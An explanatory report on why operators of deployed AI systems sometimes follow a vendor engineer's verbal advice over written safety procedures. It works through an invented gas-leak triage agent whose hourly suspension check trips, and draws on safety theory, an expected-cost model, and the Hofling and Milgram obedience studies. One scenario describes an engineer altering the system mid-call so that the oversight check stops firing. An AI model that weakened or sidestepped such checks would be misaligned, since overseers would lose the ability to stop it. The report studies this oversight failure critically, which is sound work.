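# When operators of AI systems follow vendor engineers instead of written safety procedures

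## Operators, vendor engineers and written procedures in an AI deployment

People who operate AI systems at work get written safety procedures from their own organisation and advice from the vendor, usually through an engineer who is in the room, on the phone or in a chat channel. The procedures and the advice usually agree. When they conflict, the operator has to choose, often within minutes and often alone.

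In an invented case, a gas network company uses an AI agent to read reports of suspected leaks, grade them by urgency and send out repair crews. Every hour a human dispatcher regrades fifty of those reports without seeing the agent's grades. If the agent rated three or more of them as less urgent than the dispatcher did, the operator on shift must suspend it and pass all reports to the human desk. At two on a Friday morning the count is four. The operator rings the vendor's engineer, who has been working in the building for five weeks, and the engineer says it is safe to continue. The engineer says that a new version of the model went live on Tuesday, that it grades in five steps where the old one used three, and that the hourly check is counting harmless half-step differences. Suspending the agent would also be dangerous, because it would leave two dispatchers with about two hundred reports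 on a freezing night. The engineer knows the system better than anyone else the operator can reach.

### The parties

In this report, the operator is the person who runs or supervises a deployed system at work, though AI companies and EU law also use the word for firms. The gas company is the deployer, the organisation that employs the operator and uses the AI system under its own authority. It can have its own legal duties under the EU's AI Act. The vendor engineer is a technical employee of the supplier who advises on site, by phone or by chat.

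The hourly check is part of a documented procedure, meaning a written, approved instruction for operating the system safely, including when to stop it. The engineer's guidance on the phone is verbal advice, meaning guidance given in speech or informal chat that has not gone through the deployer's approval process. Even a typed chat message counts as verbal advice, because it lacks that approval.

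Deference means acting on another person's judgement because of who they are, without checking their reasons, so it is narrower than following advice. An operator who lets the agent run because the engineer sounded sure is deferring, but one who first opens the four disputed reports and sees that the differences are trivial is not. The two cases are hard to tell apart from outside because the agent keeps running in both.

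### Why the procedure lags behind the system

The deployer's operations and safety or risk staff usually write the procedure, perhaps with a lawyer. In a small firm, one person may do all of it. The writers use the vendor's manual and test results, a risk assessment, problems found in the pilot, and the demands of regulators and insurers. A manager or committee then approves the procedure. Numerical limits tend to come from the pilot, so they reflect how the system behaved then.

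The gas company's rule shows how quickly a change in the model can make such a limit outdated, even when nobody has edited the procedure. If the agent undergraded one report in two hundred during the pilot, a random hourly sample of fifty would contain three or more such cases by chance about 0.2% of the time, causing a false alarm roughly every three weeks. If the five-step scale then raised harmless disagreements to one report in twenty-five, the same rule would trip in about a third of all hours, or some eight times a day, although the agent had become no more dangerous.

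Vendors advertise that kind of change as a benefit. When OpenAI (2026) launched a company to install its models at businesses, it promised systems "designed to improve as new models, tools, and deployment patterns come online". Microsoft likewise offers to "continuously improve" what its staff build for customers, and Amazon says its engineers, working with AI agents, can cut a deployment from months to days. Customers have good reason to want this, but a committee that approves procedures once a month cannot keep up. The changes are also often small enough to go unnoticed, such as a reworded standing instruction to the model, a different threshold, or one more database that the agent may search.

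The two sources of instruction can overlap. Amazon lists runbooks, which are step-by-step operating instructions, among the things its engineers leave with a customer, so the engineer on the phone may have drafted the procedure the operator is following. That engineer will know why a limit in the procedure is there, which is useful. But the operator may also wrongly assume that whoever wrote a rule can waive it, when the rule's authority comes from the deployer's approval.

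### The engineer inside the customer's organisation

The engineer in the gas company's building is a forward-deployed engineer, an employee of the vendor who works inside one customer's organisation to build and adapt the system there. Palantir, a data-analysis company, created the role for intelligence agencies whose requirements were hard to obtain from outside, according to TechTarget's *When should you adopt the forward-deployed model?* Until 2016, Palantir had more forward-deployed engineers than software engineers, according to Orosz's (2025) *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?*

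In OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer*, an advert for a post in London, the successful applicant will "own" a project from first discovery through design and construction to rollout, write code where that helps, and turn working patterns into playbooks for others. The company measures success by production adoption, measurable effects on the customer's work, and test results that feed back into its products. It wants people who "spot risks early and adjust without slowing down" and who keep their judgement when the stakes are high. A suspension rule deliberately slows work down, so an engineer with this brief has some reason to look for an alternative to suspension. Operators should therefore treat the engineer's advice with care, though this incentive doesn't make the advice wrong. The engineer's adoption figures would also suffer if an agent sent crews to the wrong houses.

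Some of these engineers also help with sales. Orosz reports that many start-ups win contracts with hesitant customers by offering an engineer to help with integration. After the sale, the customer is supposed to trust the vendor's engineers. *AI Deployment Engineer*, an OpenAI advert for a related post, describes the team as "trusted advisors" to customers at that stage.

The engineer's word carries particular weight with an operator because the engineer knows how the work is actually done and has access to the system. Ethan Barnes, who heads engineering at a company that automates business workflows with AI agents, says in TechTarget's *The rise of the AI forward-deployed engineer* that such engineers work inside operations "rather than from documentation or assumptions", and so find undocumented processes and manual workarounds. Barnes has an interest in this way of working, but the observation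 is plausible, and it means that the engineer may know of gaps in a procedure before its owners do. TechTarget's guide to the role gives the need for changes "in real time" as one reason to hire such an engineer. An engineer with that access can alter the system during the call as well as talk about it.

### How far the practice had spread by late 2026

Three large vendors set up dedicated organisations within about two months of each other. OpenAI announced its Deployment Company on 11 May 2026. The company had more than $4 billion of initial investment and was to get about 150 engineers and deployment specialists from Tomoro, a consultancy OpenAI was buying. A second purchase in July brought the number of forward-deployed engineers to "hundreds", according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). At the end of June, Amazon committed $1 billion to a unit within its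 cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and says the unit will embed "thousands" of engineers with customers. Microsoft followed on 2 July with $2.5 billion and 6,000 "industry and engineering experts".

These headcounts measure different things. Microsoft's 6,000 includes industry specialists as well as engineers, and most of them already worked there, according to *Microsoft is deploying 6,000 engineers for customers to accelerate AI adoption* (Tolomia, 2026). Amazon's "thousands" is a planned number. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their own counts, so the best available figure is an estimate from Barron's, in an article that also ran in Mint as *Anthropic and OpenAI race to embed engineers*. Barron's used LinkedIn profiles and recent acquisitions to count about 800 forward-deployed engineers at the two companies combined in mid-November 2026, most of them hired within the previous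 year.

Job adverts are better evidence of growth in the role than of how many people hold it. The labour-market firm Lightcast found around 200 US adverts for the role in 2023, a similar number in 2024, about 1,200 in 2025 and 7,300 in the first nine months of 2026, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of specialized engineers deployed by AWS, Anthropic*. Three of the four biggest advertisers were consultancies, whose engineers are not strictly vendor engineers. Neither are most of the people to be trained under Anthropic's *Claude Frontier Academy* (2026), a $100 million commitment to train 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027. The first cohorts come from consultancies and from customers such as Commonwealth Bank of Australia. An operator may therefore get advice from someone who was trained by the vendor but works for another employer, and it is unclear whether that person has the same authority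 in the control room as a vendor engineer.

AWS plans to send small teams of its engineers to customers for 45 days at a time, according to *Amazon’s AWS commits $1 billion toward new unit for embedded AI engineers* (Bensinger, 2026). The head of the AWS team for physical AI, which combines models with real-world hardware, also gave a figure of about 45 days in an interview reported in *Forward-deployed engineering scales physical AI* (Stevens, 2026). The video arm of the outlet that published the interview was a paid media partner of the event. Amazon says that during the placement, the customer's engineers go from watching to building to running the system by themselves.

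Gartner, an analyst firm that advises technology buyers, expects many such handovers to fail. The Japanese trade site ITmedia reported that on 29 September 2026 Gartner forecast that 70% of enterprises will have abandoned agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks and take actions themselves) built by vendors' forward-deployed engineers by 2028. According to IT-Online, Gartner's reasons were soaring costs and customers' inability to develop the systems on their own. Mukul Saha, the analyst responsible, said in IT Brew's *Most enterprises will abandon vendor FDE-built AI by 2028* that many clients lack the internal capability to take over when the vendor's term ends.

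This is an analyst firm's forecast, not a count of abandoned systems, and it concerns money and skills rather than safety. It also conflicts with Amazon's promise of self-sufficient customers, and nobody will know for some time which is closer to the truth. The forecast is still relevant to operators, because a deployer that cannot run its system without the vendor probably has nobody on staff who can judge whether the vendor's engineer is right. Gartner also advises customers to settle, at each stage of the project, who may decide what, how much human oversight the system needs, and how people will hear about exceptions.

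### Four situations that look like one

"The operator followed the engineer and not the procedure" can describe four quite different events. The gas company's night shift can illustrate all four.

The procedure may not cover the case. Suppose the regrading tool crashes and produces no count. The rule sets a limit for the count but does not cover a missing one. The engineer advises leaving the agent on until the tool restarts. An operator who agrees has not broken the rule, but the advice could still be bad. The operator lacks an escalation route, which is a way, fixed in advance, to pass the decision to someone with more authority or independence.

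The procedure may be wrong or out of date. In this case the engineer's account is correct and the count has meant little since Tuesday. An operator who keeps the agent running breaks the written rule but probably serves the public better that night, though one who suspends it has also done the job properly. The fault lies with whoever let a new model version go live without management of change, the formal process for reviewing and approving changes to equipment, settings or procedures before they take effect.

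The advice may contradict a sound procedure. Suppose the new scale is not the cause, and the new version really does underrate reports of a faint smell in a stairwell. The engineer is sincere but mistaken. An operator who continues has switched off a safeguard while it was working, and this is the only one of the four situations that is plainly a failure of compliance. Stop-work authority, the right of any worker to halt an activity they think unsafe without penalty, also matters most in this situation.

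The advice may also change the system so that the procedure no longer fits it. The engineer proposes merging the two lowest grades, does so during the call, and the count drops from four to one. The operator then complies with the rule, but its limit of three was set for the grades before the merge, and no one has asked what the limit should be now. This is the easiest of the four cases to miss, because an auditor reading the log afterwards would find perfect compliance.

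An out-of-date rule and a sound one can look identical to the operator on the phone, because the alarm is the same and the engineer sounds just as confident. Sometimes a quick check can distinguish them. If harmless half-steps trip the limit in a third of all hours, as the engineer says, the alarm should have sounded about twenty times since Tuesday. If tonight's alarm is the first, the engineer's explanation is doubtful. Few operators will have this test ready, and they need a readable log and a minute to check it.

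In all four situations, the voice is also assumed to be the engineer's. Here the operator placed the call. If the call had come in instead, the safeguard would be call-back verification, which means hanging up and calling back on a number already on file.

### What anyone has measured

No published study appears to have measured how often operators of AI systems follow a vendor engineer's advice over a written procedure. Such a study would need a record of the advice, the version of the procedure then in force, and an independent judgement of whether that procedure was sound. Advice given by phone is seldom recorded. The rate alone would also not distinguish operators who rightly ignored an outdated limit from those who overrode a working alarm.

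The existing evidence is indirect. Philosophers and economists have worked out when a layperson should trust an expert. Psychologists have tested how people respond to spoken instructions and confident advice, mostly in settings without AI. Accident investigators have reconstructed particular decisions in detail, including those that preceded the loss of an F-35A fighter whose pilot had been on a call with the manufacturer's engineers, but they see only cases that ended badly. Field studies and surveys cover vendor staff working beside operators, mostly with older technologies. Records from deployed AI and business software cover the settings most like the gas company's control room, but they are the newest and sparsest evidence.

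## Theory: when following the expert is reasonable and when it is not

Safety researchers have long disagreed about what written procedures are for. *Working to rule, or working safely?*, Hale and Borys's 2013 review of research since 1986, contrasts two views. In the first, management sets fixed, comprehensive rules for workers and tries to suppress violations. In the second, workers are the experts, and much of their competence lies in adapting rules to circumstances.

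### The case for keeping to the procedure

Many safety rules were introduced after a particular disaster. Jean-Christophe Le Coze gives two examples in the opening chapter of Le Coze and Journé's *Compliance and Initiative in the Production of Safety* (2024). In 1842, a train crashed and caught fire at Meudon, France, killing 55 passengers. Many could not get out because the controller had locked the carriage doors after departure, so railway staff afterwards left the doors unlocked. The Titanic carried half the lifeboats it needed, and later steamships had to carry enough for everyone. People who follow such rules don't have to know the history or work out the danger for themselves. Le Coze adds that rules can slow work down and raise its cost, so businesses under market pressure tend to neglect safety unless someone imposes requirements on them.

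*Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) sets out the logic of this view, which Dekker criticizes. On this view, the procedure is the best thought-out way to do the job and therefore the safest, following it mostly means applying if-then rules, and safety results when people comply. Supporters can point to a 1987 study for an aircraft manufacturer that identified pilots' departures from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents.

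The argument is especially strong for an operator on the phone at two in the morning. The gas company's staff chose their limit when nobody was urging them to keep the agent running. Unless the vendor's engineer drafted it, the limit is also a second opinion, independent of the engineer's judgement that night. Hale, Borys and Adams, in *Safety regulation*, note strong pressure to write detailed instructions for situations that leave little time to decide, such as emergencies. Detailed instructions also let anyone check compliance without waiting for an accident.

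### The case for adapting it

Dekker first objects that studies that find violations before accidents usually cover only accidents, and cites research suggesting that people depart from procedures about as often before safe outcomes. Finding out whether violations cause harm would require counting them on uneventful shifts too, which few organisations do. In another chapter of Le Coze and Journé's collection, Gudela Grote observes that organisations rarely track recoveries from difficult situations and so know little about the violations that helped.

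Dekker also argues that people often cannot do their jobs if they follow every rule, which is why working to rule is an effective form of industrial action. Aircraft mechanics may lack the right tool, or have half an hour to turn round an aeroplane with a long list of faults, so they improvise and keep unofficial notes of what works. Their supervisors see safe aircraft and assume that the mechanics followed the book. Following a rule can also be dangerous. In the Mann Gulch forest fire of 1949, the firefighters who died were the ones who obeyed the standing instruction to carry their tools everywhere.

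On this second view, a procedure is a resource for action. It can't specify every situation it applies to, so someone has to judge whether it fits. Dekker illustrates this with a Swissair airliner that crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998 after smoke appeared in the cockpit. The co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and dump fuel early. The captain insisted on working through the checklists for smoke and fire and put off the decision about fuel. All 229 people on board died. Dekker does not claim that a faster descent would have saved them, and stresses that the crew could not know how badly damaged the aircraft was or how much time they had.

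People who stick to a procedure that no longer fits may cause harm, and investigators then blame them for inflexibility. If they depart from it and fail, investigators blame them for the departure. Dekker calls this a double bind. Stricter enforcement leads to more failures to adapt, and giving leeway to people without the skill to use it leads to more failed adaptations. Dekker recommends studying why practice departs from procedure and training people to judge when to adapt, but concedes that how to train them "remains elusive". That is a serious gap for a deployer whose operators have had three days with a new model version.

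The two views are closer in practice than in theory. Even the US Department of Energy's *Human Performance Handbook* (2009) lists following procedures "cookbook-style" as risky behaviour, alongside skipping a procedure because the task seems routine. In Chemical Processing's *Process Safety* (2025), process-safety engineer Trish Kerin uses "wilful compliance" to mean knowingly following a wrong procedure because the workplace discourages challenge. Kerin wants workers to challenge such procedures, but wants the organisation to manage any resulting change.

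Grote proposes matching the type of rule to the uncertainty. Where the right action is clear in advance, the rule should specify it. Where the right action depends on information that will emerge only at the time, the rule should specify what to find out and whom to consult. Where little can be known beforehand, the rule can only set priorities. The gas company's suspension rule is of the first type, but the new model version may have created a problem that calls for the second. Hale and colleagues likewise favour detailed rules where time is short and field expertise where the situation is new. The night-shift operator's case is hard because both conditions apply.

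Neither view recommends deferring to the engineer, since even Dekker wants the person at the controls to judge when and how to adapt. The two views differ on an operator who checks the disputed reports, finds them harmless and keeps the agent running. Dekker could count that as skilled work, while someone who holds the first view would call it a violation that happened to end well.

### Moving the decision to the expert

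Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe study high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work under trying conditions and have fewer accidents than one would expect. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres are standard examples. One of the five principles in their book *Managing the Unexpected* is "deference to expertise", meaning that authority over a decision should move to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank. They use "deference" more broadly than the definition given earlier.

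Weick and Sutcliffe's main case in the 2007 edition is a fire at Cerro Grande, New Mexico, in May 2000. A crew lit a planned burn to clear 300 acres, and it burned more actively than expected. At three in the morning, with only six people left on the mountain, the crew's leader, Mike Powell, asked the regional dispatcher for twenty fresh firefighters. The dispatcher replied that the request would have to wait for a supervisor who came in at seven. The new crew arrived at eleven, and two hours later the fire escaped. Strong winds eventually drove it into Los Alamos, where it burned down 235 homes. Weick and Sutcliffe fault the dispatcher for deferring to authority instead of to Powell, who was at the fire and understood it.

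The principle requires knowledge of the particular event. Weick and Sutcliffe write that long experience is not enough, since people can repeat the same experience and learn little from it. Reputation is not enough either. *Principle 5*, their later chapter on the subject, opens with a remark by three other researchers that snake oil salesmen and radiologists both meet the minimum criterion of expertise, because each has a public that takes them for experts. Gordon (2016), in *Encouraging all members of a medical team to speak up*, stresses that Weick and Sutcliffe base expertise on front-line experience, whereas hospitals tend to base it on degrees and titles.

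Everyone else also has to keep watching for problems. Paul Gleason, a renowned firefighter, took charge at Cerro Grande on the Friday morning. Weick and Sutcliffe raise the remote possibility that others on the scene then relaxed because they assumed he would notice anything amiss. Whom to follow also depends on the stakes. Vogus, Sutcliffe and Weick's *Doing No Harm* describes a study of hospital trauma teams in which the best leaders handed control to junior colleagues according to their expertise and the severity of the case.

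A vendor engineer meets these conditions for some parts of a decision but not for others. In the gas company's case, the engineer is probably the best person to say whether Tuesday's version grades in five steps. The dispatcher who read the four disputed reports is better placed to say whether the differences are trivial. The shift supervisor would know whether two dispatchers can handle two hundred reports on a freezing night. The deployer's management must decide how much risk to accept in the meantime, and product knowledge doesn't settle that question. An engineer who says "it's safe to continue" is answering all four questions. After five weeks in the building, the engineer will know something about the site, and more than an engineer at a remote support desk would.

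Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, draws on engineering research on automated systems to recommend that designers and operators align their mental models of how the system behaves. After an update, the operator's model of the AI is out of date, while the engineer may have a poor model of the work around it. A conversation in which they correct each other is valuable, but it takes longer than a yes-or-no answer.

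The evidence behind the principle is also thinner than its influence suggests. Weick and Sutcliffe (2015) acknowledge in *Managing the Unexpected* that the three organisations in the original studies were all "best of their class". Studying only good performers cannot show whether bad ones defer to experts just as readily. Dekker raises the reverse problem with accident studies, which look only at failures.

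### Why operators might defer

Researchers and practitioners have proposed several causes of deference. Most of the evidence comes from other kinds of work, so applying it to vendor engineers is partly inference.

The most obvious reason operators defer to vendor engineers is that the engineers know more. The engineer can see logs and release notes that the operator can't see or interpret, so the operator can't test the engineer's explanation and accepts it whole. The Department of Energy handbook describes a "halo effect" in which people stop checking a colleague's work because of that colleague's experience or education. Its example is a surgical team that becomes less vigilant because a renowned surgeon is leading it.

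Perceived authority can have the same effect without any difference in knowledge. The handbook's example is the Air Florida jet that took off from Washington in a snowstorm in January 1982. The co-pilot pointed out odd engine readings at least five times but did not oppose the captain's decision to continue. The aircraft had about three quarters of the thrust it needed and hit a bridge, and 74 of the 79 people on board died. A vendor engineer has no formal rank over an operator, but may have written the runbook and trained the whole shift. The obedience experiments suggest that people defer to weaker signs of authority than these.

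An engineer is also easier to consult than a document. The operator has to find the right page of a procedure and decide whether it applies, whereas the engineer can answer the operator's specific question. Procedures often add to this difference. According to guidance from HPOG (2021), an oil and gas industry group, irrelevant procedures encourage deviation and having too many discourages use. Surveys of procedure use can test this. Ease of access also affects which person the operator asks. According to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *If in doubt ask the expert*, which advises making it easy and safe to ask, people in organisations often fail to seek out whoever knows most. An operator working at night may ask the engineer simply because the engineer is available.

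People under time pressure favour whichever answer lets the work go on. In *Overcoming dysfunctional momentum*, Barton and Sutcliffe (2009) found that people reconsidered their course when someone voiced a concern or sought another view, and that noticing early warning signs was not enough by itself. In *Learning When to Stop Momentum*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, they advise managers to create interruptions at which people can ask questions. The gas company's hourly count is such an interruption, and a quick reassurance from the engineer ends it before anyone has asked many questions.

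An operator in the double bind fears blame both for a needless suspension and for a missed leak. Getting the vendor's advice first can reduce both risks, because the operator can say they followed an expert if things go wrong. This may not actually protect them, since Dobbe cites research showing that organisations blame front-line operators of AI systems for wider failures over which they had little control. But the expectation of protection can still influence the operator's decision on the night.

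The vendor's commercial interest affects the engineer's advice even when the engineer is honest. Weick and Sutcliffe describe how Washington Mutual, an American bank that failed in 2008, adopted the idea that "we are all in sales". Staff then saw warning signs about risky loans as sales issues, and senior managers ignored the risk team. These were the bank's own employees, so the parallel with a vendor is loose. But an engineer whose success depends on customers adopting the system may think of a harmless explanation for an alarm first and stop looking once it fits.

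Of these causes, only the engineer's greater knowledge gives the operator a reason to expect the advice to be right. The others would lead the operator to defer just as much to a mistaken engineer.

### What the advice is worth: a worked example

Whether an operator should follow the engineer depends on how often such advice is wrong and how much the mistakes cost. In an invented example, suspending the AI system costs $20,000 and always prevents the harm. Continuing, as the engineer advises, costs nothing if the engineer is right and $1,000,000 if not.

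If the advice is wrong with probability *p*, following it costs *p* × 1,000,000 on average. That is less than the 20,000 cost of suspending only when *p* is below 2%. Following even an engineer who is right 95% of the time costs 50,000 on average, two and a half times as much as suspending.

A third option is to have someone check the advice. The check costs 2,000, catches three quarters of wrong advice and never rejects correct advice. An engineer with a 5% error rate is wrong 20 times in 400 such calls.

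- The checks cost 400 × 2,000 = 800,000.
- The checker catches 15 of the mistakes, and the operator suspends each time, at a cost of 15 × 20,000 = 300,000.
- The checker misses the other 5, which cost 5 × 1,000,000 = 5,000,000.

The total is 6,100,000, or 15,250 per call, which is less than the cost of either suspending or following. Each wrong piece of advice costs an average of 0.75 × 20,000 + 0.25 × 1,000,000 = 265,000, so in general the checked option costs 2,000 + 265,000 × *p* per call.

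| Advice that is wrong | Always suspend | Always follow | Check, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 1,000 | 2,265 |
| 1% | 20,000 | 10,000 | 4,650 |
| 5% | 20,000 | 50,000 | 15,250 |
| 10% | 20,000 | 100,000 | 28,500 |

Checking is the best option when between about 0.3% and 6.8% of the advice is wrong. Below that range the check isn't worth doing, and above it the operator should suspend without asking.

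The relevant error rate is the engineer's rate on calls where the advice contradicts the procedure, which may differ greatly from the overall rate. Suppose an engineer answers 1,000 calls and gets 10 wrong. If 950 answers agree with the procedure and all 10 mistakes are among the other 50, the advice is wrong in one conflict out of five. Suspending then costs 20,000, checking costs 55,000 and following the advice costs 200,000. If the procedure is outdated and constantly raises false alarms, the engineer may instead be right in nearly every conflict.

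Suspending may also be less safe than the example assumes. If handing two hundred reports to two tired dispatchers carried a 1% chance of the same million-unit loss, the average loss from suspending would be 30,000 units, and following the engineer would be better as long as the error rate was below 3%.

A real checker will sometimes reject good advice, but at the 5% error rate, checking still beats suspending as long as the checker rejects fewer than a quarter of the engineer's correct answers. Missed mistakes matter more. A checker who caught half of the wrong advice would bring the average to 27,500, and checking beats suspending only if the checker catches more than about 65% of the wrong advice.

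Sometimes harm could occur before the operator finishes checking, so the operator has to suspend the system first and ask afterwards. If that pause costs 4,000 whenever the system then resumes, the average cost rises to 19,100, barely less than that of suspending outright.

The weakest assumption is that the checker's mistakes are independent of the engineer's. The Department of Energy handbook gives the example of a maintenance technician who errs once in a thousand tasks and a supervisor who checks the work. If the two err independently, a mistake gets past both of them once in a million tasks. If the supervisor assumes the technician is competent and barely looks, the rate rises to the technician's own rate of one in a thousand.

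A careful checker who uses the same information can repeat the original mistake. Before the Cerro Grande fire, Powell rated the difficulty of the burn using an incorrect scale posted online. According to *Managing the Unexpected*, he used the scale correctly and got a low-to-moderate rating, when the proper scale would have given moderate to high. A colleague who repeated the calculation from the same web page would have got the same wrong rating.

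Suppose the checker misses every mistake that comes from a source shared with the engineer, such as faulty release notes, but still catches three quarters of the others. If half of the engineer's mistakes come from shared sources, the checker catches only 37.5% of wrong advice and the average cost rises to 33,625. Suspending becomes cheaper than checking once more than about 13% of the engineer's mistakes come from shared sources.

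By this reasoning, a second vendor engineer with the same release notes would be a poor checker for the gas company. The dispatcher who regraded the fifty reports blind would be a better checker but could not tell the operator whether Tuesday's version had changed the scale.

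## Experiments on spoken instructions, authority and advice

### An overdose ordered by telephone

In the 1960s the American psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues tested whether nurses would follow a spoken order that broke their hospital's written rules. A researcher calling himself Dr Smith, from the psychiatry department, telephoned 22 nurses on night duty who had never met him and did not know they were in an experiment. He asked each nurse to check the medicine cabinet for a drug called Astroten, labelled with a maximum daily dose of 10 mg, and then told the nurse to give 20 mg to a Mr Jones. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation when he reached the ward in about ten minutes.

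The hospital did not allow nurses to give medication on a telephone order, and Astroten was not on the ward's stock list. Even so, 21 of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug, according to *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* on the reference site Simply Psychology. Astroten was a sugar pill, and a hidden observer stopped each nurse before any patient took it. Only one nurse questioned who Dr Smith was. JoVE, which publishes science teaching videos, adds that the nurses hesitated very little and later described embarrassment, mild anxiety and guilt.

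Interviews soon after the calls showed that about half of the 21 nurses had not noticed the dose limit. The others assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. A clearer label might have helped the nurses who missed the limit, but not the ones who read it and carried on. Only one nurse refused, so nearly everyone who saw the limit went ahead. The gas company's operator is more like the nurses who saw the limit, because the operator rang the engineer about the alarm.

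The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if a nurse refused. People broke the ban on telephone orders so often that it had probably stopped working as a warning. An operator whose shift regularly gets waivers from the engineer by phone would be in a similar position. Hofling's team had no comparison condition, so they could not tell how much of the obedience came from habit, hurry or the caller's title.

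The researchers also asked 33 people at another hospital what they would do in the same situation. All 21 student nurses and 10 of the 12 graduate nurses said they would refuse. These were not the people who took the calls, most were still students, and none had an impatient doctor on the line, so we can conclude little from the size of the gap between what they said and what the nurses who took the calls did. A later study avoided part of this problem by testing the same people twice. JoVE's *Milgram's Obedience to Authority* describes how Martin and Bull (2008) had junior midwives record their views on good practice in private. A senior midwife then asked them to do something they had said they opposed, and most of them did it. Deployers should not put much trust in what operators say in a training session about whether they would suspend the agent against the engineer's advice.

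### Nurses who knew the drug

Rank and Jacobson tried to repeat Hofling's result in 1977, under conditions closer to everyday hospital work. They telephoned 18 nurses and ordered an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew. The caller used the name of a real doctor whom the nurses also knew, and they were free to consult colleagues. Only two of the 18 prepared to give the overdose.

Both samples are small, but chance is not a plausible explanation for a difference this large, so something about the situation must have affected the results. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fits the count, is 77% to almost 100% for Hofling's nurses and 1% to 35% for Rank and Jacobson's.

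One possible explanation is that the drug was familiar. A nurse who knows what too much Valium does can judge the order, but nobody could know anything about Astroten beyond its label. When people are unsure of the right answer, other people's judgement can sway them, which psychologists call informational social influence. Macmillan's *How Others Influence Our Behavior*, a textbook chapter, illustrates this with people in a dark room who had to estimate how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary, but their estimates converged once they could hear one another.

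Access to colleagues is another possible explanation. The same chapter describes Solomon Asch's experiments, in which actors gave obviously wrong answers about the length of a line and the real participant often went along. Participants conformed much less if one actor disagreed with the others, even when that actor's answer was also wrong. A nurse who turns to a colleague may likewise feel less alone in doubting, regardless of what the colleague knows about Valium.

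The doctor's name also changed, though a real name would if anything have made the order more credible. Because all three features changed together, nobody can tell which of them mattered, and telephoning more nurses under the same two sets of conditions would not help. Separating the effects of three features takes eight groups, one for each combination. The 40 nurses in the two studies would make only five per group, too few to distinguish a compliance rate of 90% from one of 50% with any confidence.

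The gas company's operator shares some of each group's circumstances. The model version is three days old and, as with Astroten, nobody at hand understands it. But the operator knows the engineer and could ask the dispatchers about the disputed reports.

More recent simulations suggest that having colleagues in the room does not reliably stop people from following a wrong order. Delaloye and colleagues (2020) ran a simulated resuscitation of a child with 48 hospital teams, in which an actor playing a senior doctor ordered the wrong heart drug. Simply Psychology reports that exactly half of the teams followed the order. Teams were more likely to follow it when members challenged one another poorly and when the actor behaved more hierarchically. These are associations, since the researchers did not assign teams to challenge well or badly.

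*A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (Violato, Witschen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether students would challenge a senior doctor. Respiratory therapy and paramedic students assisted an actor playing the doctor, who repeatedly failed to put a breathing tube into a mannequin. Of 59 students, 38 challenged the doctor directly and 21 did not, although they had practised speaking up about two weeks earlier. For some students, the researchers added a distressed relative who interrupted with questions. They expected the extra mental load to make students more obedient, but these students challenged the doctor more often. This is a reason not to assume that a busy operator will always defer. However, the upset relative may also have reminded students that the patient was in danger, and operators in a busy control room might not have such a reminder.

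### Orders from a distance and orders that conflict

Stanley Milgram's experiments, begun at Yale University in 1961, resemble an operator's job less than Hofling's do, but Milgram ran 23 versions, which allow comparisons that the hospital studies don't. In the standard version a volunteer, the "teacher", tested a "learner" in another room on pairs of words and gave what appeared to be an electric shock for each mistake. The shocks rose in thirty steps from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor who received no shocks but cried out, demanded to be released and eventually fell silent. Whenever the teacher hesitated, an experimenter in the same room ordered the teacher to continue.

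Psychiatrists had predicted that about one person in a thousand would give the highest shock, but 25 of 40 did in the standard version of Milgram's experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) compares the versions using Milgram's published descriptions, archived notes and data sheets. The versions below are the most relevant to an operator taking instructions from a vendor engineer.

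| Version | Went to 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: experimenter in the room | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Experimenter leaves, with a phone number for contact | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 | 37.5% |
| Two experimenters disagree | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Two other teachers, both actors, refuse | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Another person gives the shocks | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
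| Teacher chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

Stanley Milgram wrote in *The Perils of Obedience* that only a third as many people obeyed fully when the experimenter gave orders by telephone, and that the experimenter could often get a disobedient participant to resume by coming back into the room. This suggests that operators would find it harder to refuse an engineer in the control room than one on the phone.

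In Hofling's study, however, nearly every nurse complied with a doctor who gave the order by telephone. The nurse had to agree once to something that resembled normal work, while Milgram's teacher had to press switch after switch as someone screamed. Following an engineer's advice to "leave it running" is much more like the nurse's task, so the low obedience rate in Milgram's telephone version is weak evidence that operators would resist engineers who advise remotely.

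Disagreement between authorities also had a large effect. Milgram reported that when two experimenters of equal status gave incompatible orders, no participant gave a shock beyond the point where the experimenters disagreed. Haslam and colleagues instead count 4 of 20 participants as obedient. This version of the experiment had two parts, and they used the second because the first ended at 150 volts, when some participants had not yet had the chance to defy the experimenter.

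Conflicting instructions to an operator have the protective effect that Milgram saw only if the system stops, or someone stops it, while people argue. In Milgram's experiment, the teacher had to act to continue the harm, so a participant paralysed by conflicting orders stopped giving shocks. The gas company's agent keeps grading reports unless somebody suspends it, so if the shift supervisor says to stop, the engineer says to go on and the operator freezes, the grading continues.

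Obedience was highest when the participant only read out the word pairs and someone else gave the shocks. The operator is in a similar position when the engineer offers to merge two grades from their own laptop and the operator only agrees. The operator hasn't touched the system, and may feel that the change is the engineer's doing.

Haslam and colleagues also found that explicit direction mattered more than any other factor they examined. Across all versions, 49% of participants went to 450 volts when someone told them to increase the shocks, compared with 12% when they or their group could choose the level. An engineer who says "keep it on" may therefore have more influence than one who explains the five-step scale and leaves the decision to the operator. The difference would probably be smaller in a control room. Milgram's participants mostly chose mild shocks when the choice was theirs,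 because they did not want to hurt anyone. An operator facing two hundred reports on a freezing night already wants to keep the agent running, so mild reassurance may be enough to persuade them to do it.

Most of these versions had only 40 participants, and some had 20. Haslam and colleagues note that many participants doubted that the shocks were real, and that recordings show that the experimenter often departed from the script. The differences between versions are therefore more useful than the exact percentages, though they also depend on how seriously participants took each set-up.

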